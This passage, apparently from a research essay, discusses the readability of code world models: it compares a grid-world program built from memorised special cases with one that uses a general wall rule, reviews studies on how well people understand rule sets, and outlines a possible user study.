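Both programs compute their own predictions, so the code a person reads is the code that runs. Explanations of neural networks lack this guarantee. In the user study for *RuleMatrix* (2018), a tool that displays rules as a matrix, participants read 20 rules that were extracted from a neural network and only approximated its predictions. For a world model, the guarantee holds only if the reader sees everything the program uses, such as PatchWorld's store of observed texts or the fitted weights in *PoE-World*.

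Line by line, S is easier to read than R. S's first special case stops the agent at (1, 4) when the action is left, and a reader can understand it without seeing the rest of the program. To understand R's condition, the reader has to know what the helper function computes and what the wall set contains.

The difference appears in a state that isn't in the log. Suppose the agent is at (2, 8) and tries to move up into the border wall at (2, 9). None of S's six conditions match, so a careful reader will correctly predict that S moves the agent into the wall. If they trust S, they will wrongly expect the environment to do the same.

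A reader might notice that all six special cases involve cells beside the border and guess the wall rule. But the reader would be inferring it from the same six examples the language model had, and could have done so from the log alone.

Editing causes more trouble. If someone puts a wall at (5, 5) in the plain layout, R needs no edit because the walls are part of the state, but S needs four new special cases: right at (4, 5), left at (6, 5), up at (5, 4) and down at (5, 6).

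If the wall then moves one cell to the right, to (6, 5), the editor has to replace all four special cases. If the old ones stay, the agent can't enter (5, 5) from the left, from below or from above, although the cell is now open. Each edit is local, which fits the claim of local repair, but a single wall takes four lines and nothing in the code links them.

Special-cased code is also harder to verify. R returns a new position only if that position is not in the wall set, so a reader can see from two lines that the agent never moves into a wall in any layout. If S had special cases for all 32 blocked moves of the plain layout, it would keep the agent out of walls only in that layout, and a reader would have to compare 32 branches with 32 border moves to confirm this.

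### How much a reader can take in

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for learning programs, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. A weak learner improves its predictions with data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner, the highest standard, communicates its hypothesis so that people can use it. A system that writes S, or even the lookup table T, is a strong learner by this definition, since both are written in explicit symbols.

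In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment on the ultra-strong standard. Participants could not reliably infer a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply it to new cases when given a symbolic definition that a learning system had produced.

A learned program can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, played by occupying cells on islands, and asked them to choose between two moves. Participants who received explanations based on machine-learned rules did significantly better than people who learned by themselves when the rules were short and easy to apply, and significantly worse when they were not.

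Ai and colleagues use the term "cognitive window" for the range in which an explanation helps. The window limits both how complex the rules are and how much work it takes to apply them. Their learning system stays closer to this window by using a shortcut that counts pairs, which are lines where a player has two marks and the third cell is empty. At one stage of the game, a winning move is one that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent none. Without the shortcut, a person has to work through the possible replies.

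According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Michie had described a similar "human window", in which people can understand programs that balance storage against computation. T lies at one extreme, with 40 entries to store and almost nothing to compute. At the other extreme is a chess program that contains only the rules and searches for the best move. The rules fit on a page, but nobody can carry out the search by hand. A program without special cases can therefore still be unreadable if its general rules take too many steps to apply.

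Most other evidence comes from classifiers, models that assign cases to categories. Ai and colleagues recount that early learning systems produced decision trees for chess endgames so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. A later system limited each definition to about seven clauses, a number based on estimates of human short-term memory. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes reasoning about a model as "extremely hard" once the number of rules or conditions grows.

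In the *RuleMatrix* study, participants took about 15 minutes on average to complete 12 tasks with a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. They needed extra time for a task that required comparing several rules and features. Judging whether S contains the wall rule is a task of this kind, since a reader has to compare the six special cases and notice what they share.

Rules are also harder to read when their order matters. *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists, where a rule applies only if the conditions of all earlier rules are false. S's last line, which moves the agent, is the final "else" in such a list, so a reader must rule out every special case to know that it applies. If a reader judges each condition correctly 99 per cent of the time,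 the chance of judging them all correctly is 94 per cent for 6 special cases, 72 per cent for 32 and 13 per cent for 200.

*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists several factors that researchers use to measure the complexity of a rule set: the number of rules, the number of attributes, the overlap between rules, the length of the longest rule and the number of distinct values in the conditions. At the time, there was no complete study of how these factors affect understanding. S has more rules than R and many more distinct values, but its rules are short and don't overlap, so these factors don't show how much harder S is to understand.

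Some researchers also doubt that smaller models are easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) quotes a remark from 2000 that no study had shown this, and cites more recent evidence that experts don't always prefer shorter rules. But preference differs from comprehension, which the paper defines as the ability to apply a model by hand to new data. An expert may prefer a longer rule because its extra conditions agree with what they know, but S's extra conditions are coordinates, which don't match anything a reader already knows.

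### Readability that nobody measured

Most papers on programmatic policies claim their programs are readable without testing it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, note that researchers commonly print a few programs and call them interpretable. They point out that a neural network is also a program, in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes, so being a program can't be enough to make a policy interpretable.

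They measured readability with language models as readers. One instance of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in ordinary language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account. Another instance tries to rebuild the program from that explanation alone. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's, taking the best of five attempts.

The main test used 20 synthesized programs that play a real-time strategy game. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in about 94 per cent of game states. Bashir and colleagues then added lines that did not change the programs' behaviour.

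| Programs | Original | Fewer useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized (10 or 23 lines added) | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Written by people (38 or 71 lines added) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Another program picked at random from the synthesized set agreed with the original in 73.3% of states. By this measure, reading the program with 23 useless lines was therefore no more informative than picking another one at random. When a repair adds a general rule to a world model but leaves the old special cases in place, those cases become useless lines, so this result supports deleting them.

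The score would not flag S itself. An explanation may include numbers, so the explainer could list the six positions and the reconstructor could rebuild S perfectly. The score measures whether a reader can recover the program's behaviour, not whether that behaviour matches the environment. Bashir and colleagues also warn that a language model may know a game better than the people meant to learn from the program, and they still regard user studies as the best evidence.

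Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, likewise criticise papers that claim interpretability without evaluating it. They build on simulatability, which means how well a person can follow a model from input to output. They estimate its two parts separately, using the program's running time for how hard it is to compute one answer by hand and its size in bytes for how hard it is to read the whole model.

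The two measures can rank programs differently. A deep decision tree is large, but each answer uses only one path through it. The difference is even clearer in T, which answers with a single lookup, as fast as any program here, but is the longest of the grid programs. T is therefore "simulatable" for a reader who needs one answer, but not for one who wants to understand the whole program.

Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy as plain sequential code, which they call unfolding. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores despite very different numbers of parameters, because a call such as `policy.predict(s)` hides the calculation. Unfolding would also help with world models that keep special cases in a data file or pack them into one line, as S2 does.

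Some developers limit program size instead. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling tasks, states that "large programs are hard for humans to understand" and caps the depth of its programs at four. The drawback is that deeper programs can represent stronger policies. A developer could cap a world model in the same way, but the limit might exclude true rules along with special cases.

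Bai and colleagues say their claims about the interpretability of code world models rest on programs that people can inspect and on execution diagnostics, "rather than user studies". They also warn that a program can look interpretable while containing wrong rules. No group appears to have published a study in which people read a code world model and answered questions about it.

### Special cases compared with memorisation in a neural network

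Even without such a study, code has an advantage over a neural network. Bai and Xiong argue that when a neural network's prediction is wrong, there is no equation or program that a person or an algorithm can inspect and repair. In S, every memorised transition has its own line, which a person can read and edit.

A small neural network for the grid world could take as input the agent's two coordinates, the four possible actions and a 0 or 1 for each of the 100 cells to mark the walls. With two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs for the new position, it would have 11,138 adjustable numbers. If the network has memorised that an agent at (1, 4) cannot go left, that fact is not stored in any single number, and changing any one number may also change predictions for many other states.

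A researcher can detect memorisation in a neural network, for example by retraining it without one transition and checking whether it then mispredicts that transition. This takes one training run per transition and shows what the network memorised, but not where the network stores it. Held-out tests work equally well on networks and programs, but code has an advantage once a test fails, because a reviewer can find the branch responsible, delete it and check that no other prediction changes.

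This advantage comes from separate, explicit conditions, which not all code has. Kohler and colleagues print an unfolded policy for a small driving task that computes three scores and takes the action with the highest. One score is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575. A reader can calculate the result but couldn't tell from the formula if the coefficients reflected a few odd examples.

*PoE-World* falls between the two. Each of its small programs is readable, but a reader has to multiply their weighted probabilities to find out what the model predicts. In Khan and colleagues' system, a reader can ignore the laws whose preconditions fail, but has to check every precondition first.

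Length makes code harder to inspect, but less so for checks that a computer can run. Suppose a program has 400 branches, its log has 10,000 transitions, and each prediction takes a tenth of a millisecond. Replaying the log takes a second, so deleting each branch in turn and replaying the log takes under seven minutes. Some special cases affect the score only when deleted together with another branch. Testing all 79,800 pairs would take about 22 hours, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical.

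A person still has to read the code to recognise a special case. At ten seconds per line, reading 4,000 lines once takes about 11 hours. Sorting the branches by support reduces how many need checking, but a person still has to judge each of those, and misleading names or comments make that harder.

The advantage is also smaller for wrong general rules, which are just as visible in the code but look as plausible as correct ones.

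### A test with readers

An experiment could show what readers gain from special-cased code. Participants would study either a special-cased program or a refactored one, then predict transitions that are not in the log, and the experimenter would compare the two groups' predictions.

Existing studies have tested how people understand generated code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) studied how beginners understand code written by language models by having 32 students each predict the outputs of five functions on three test cases. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) had participants explain what each subroutine in a synthesized program did and then trace the program on a specific input. Each participant saw one of two randomly assigned sets of function names.

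For the grid world, the experimenter would randomly assign programmers to three groups. One would get only the 40 logged transitions, another would get S, and the third would get R. The group without code is necessary because Ai and colleagues found that explanations can do harm, and comparing only the two programs would not show whether either one did.

Each participant would then see 20 new states, each paired with an action, and answer what the program will predict and what will happen in the environment. The group without code would answer only the question about the environment. The table gives the expected scores of a reader who makes no mistakes and believes the code.

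| New transitions | S: program's answer | S: environment | R: program's answer | R: environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open moves | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 moves blocked by the border, not in the log | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 moves blocked by interior walls | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

If S had a perfect score on the program's answers but a low score on the environment, readers would have understood the code and learned the wrong thing from it. Real readers will also make mistakes tracing the code, which would lower the scores on the program's answers.

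Participants must not be able to answer from what they already know. Anyone who sees a variable called `walls` will guess that agents can't walk through them, even after reading S. The experimenter should therefore use neutral names, such as "marked cells", and an unfamiliar rule. Ai and colleagues similarly disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands.

This design would not separate readability from correctness, because R is right about the environment and S is wrong. Another group could read the version of S with all 32 special cases for the plain layout. That version makes exactly the same predictions as R in that layout, so any difference in how well readers predict the program's answers there must come from the form of the code.

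Whether participants can keep the code in front of them also matters. If they can, they only need to find the right entry to answer a question about T. If the experimenter takes the code away after a few minutes, they have to answer from memory, which is closer to the definition Ai and colleagues use, accuracy on new material after brief study. Running both versions would show whether special cases are hard to trace or only hard to learn from.

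An editing task would test the claim that people can change the model. Each participant would move a wall in the program they had studied, and the experimenter would record how long the edit took and how many wrong predictions the edited program made.

A small experiment can detect a large difference. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 16 participants per group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points with the same chance takes about 63 per group. The same test on a published world model would also need programs that several people could read in the time available, which rules out the whole of *PoE-World*.

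Language models might replace some participants in a pilot. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) tests whether models can predict how people answered in earlier code-comprehension experiments, including one in which 208 people gave the output of JavaScript code. But a language model used as a reader may answer questions about the environment correctly from its training data, without learning anything from the code. There is also some evidence that language models' explanations don't reliably teach people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that they are not yet good enough to teach an active learning strategy.
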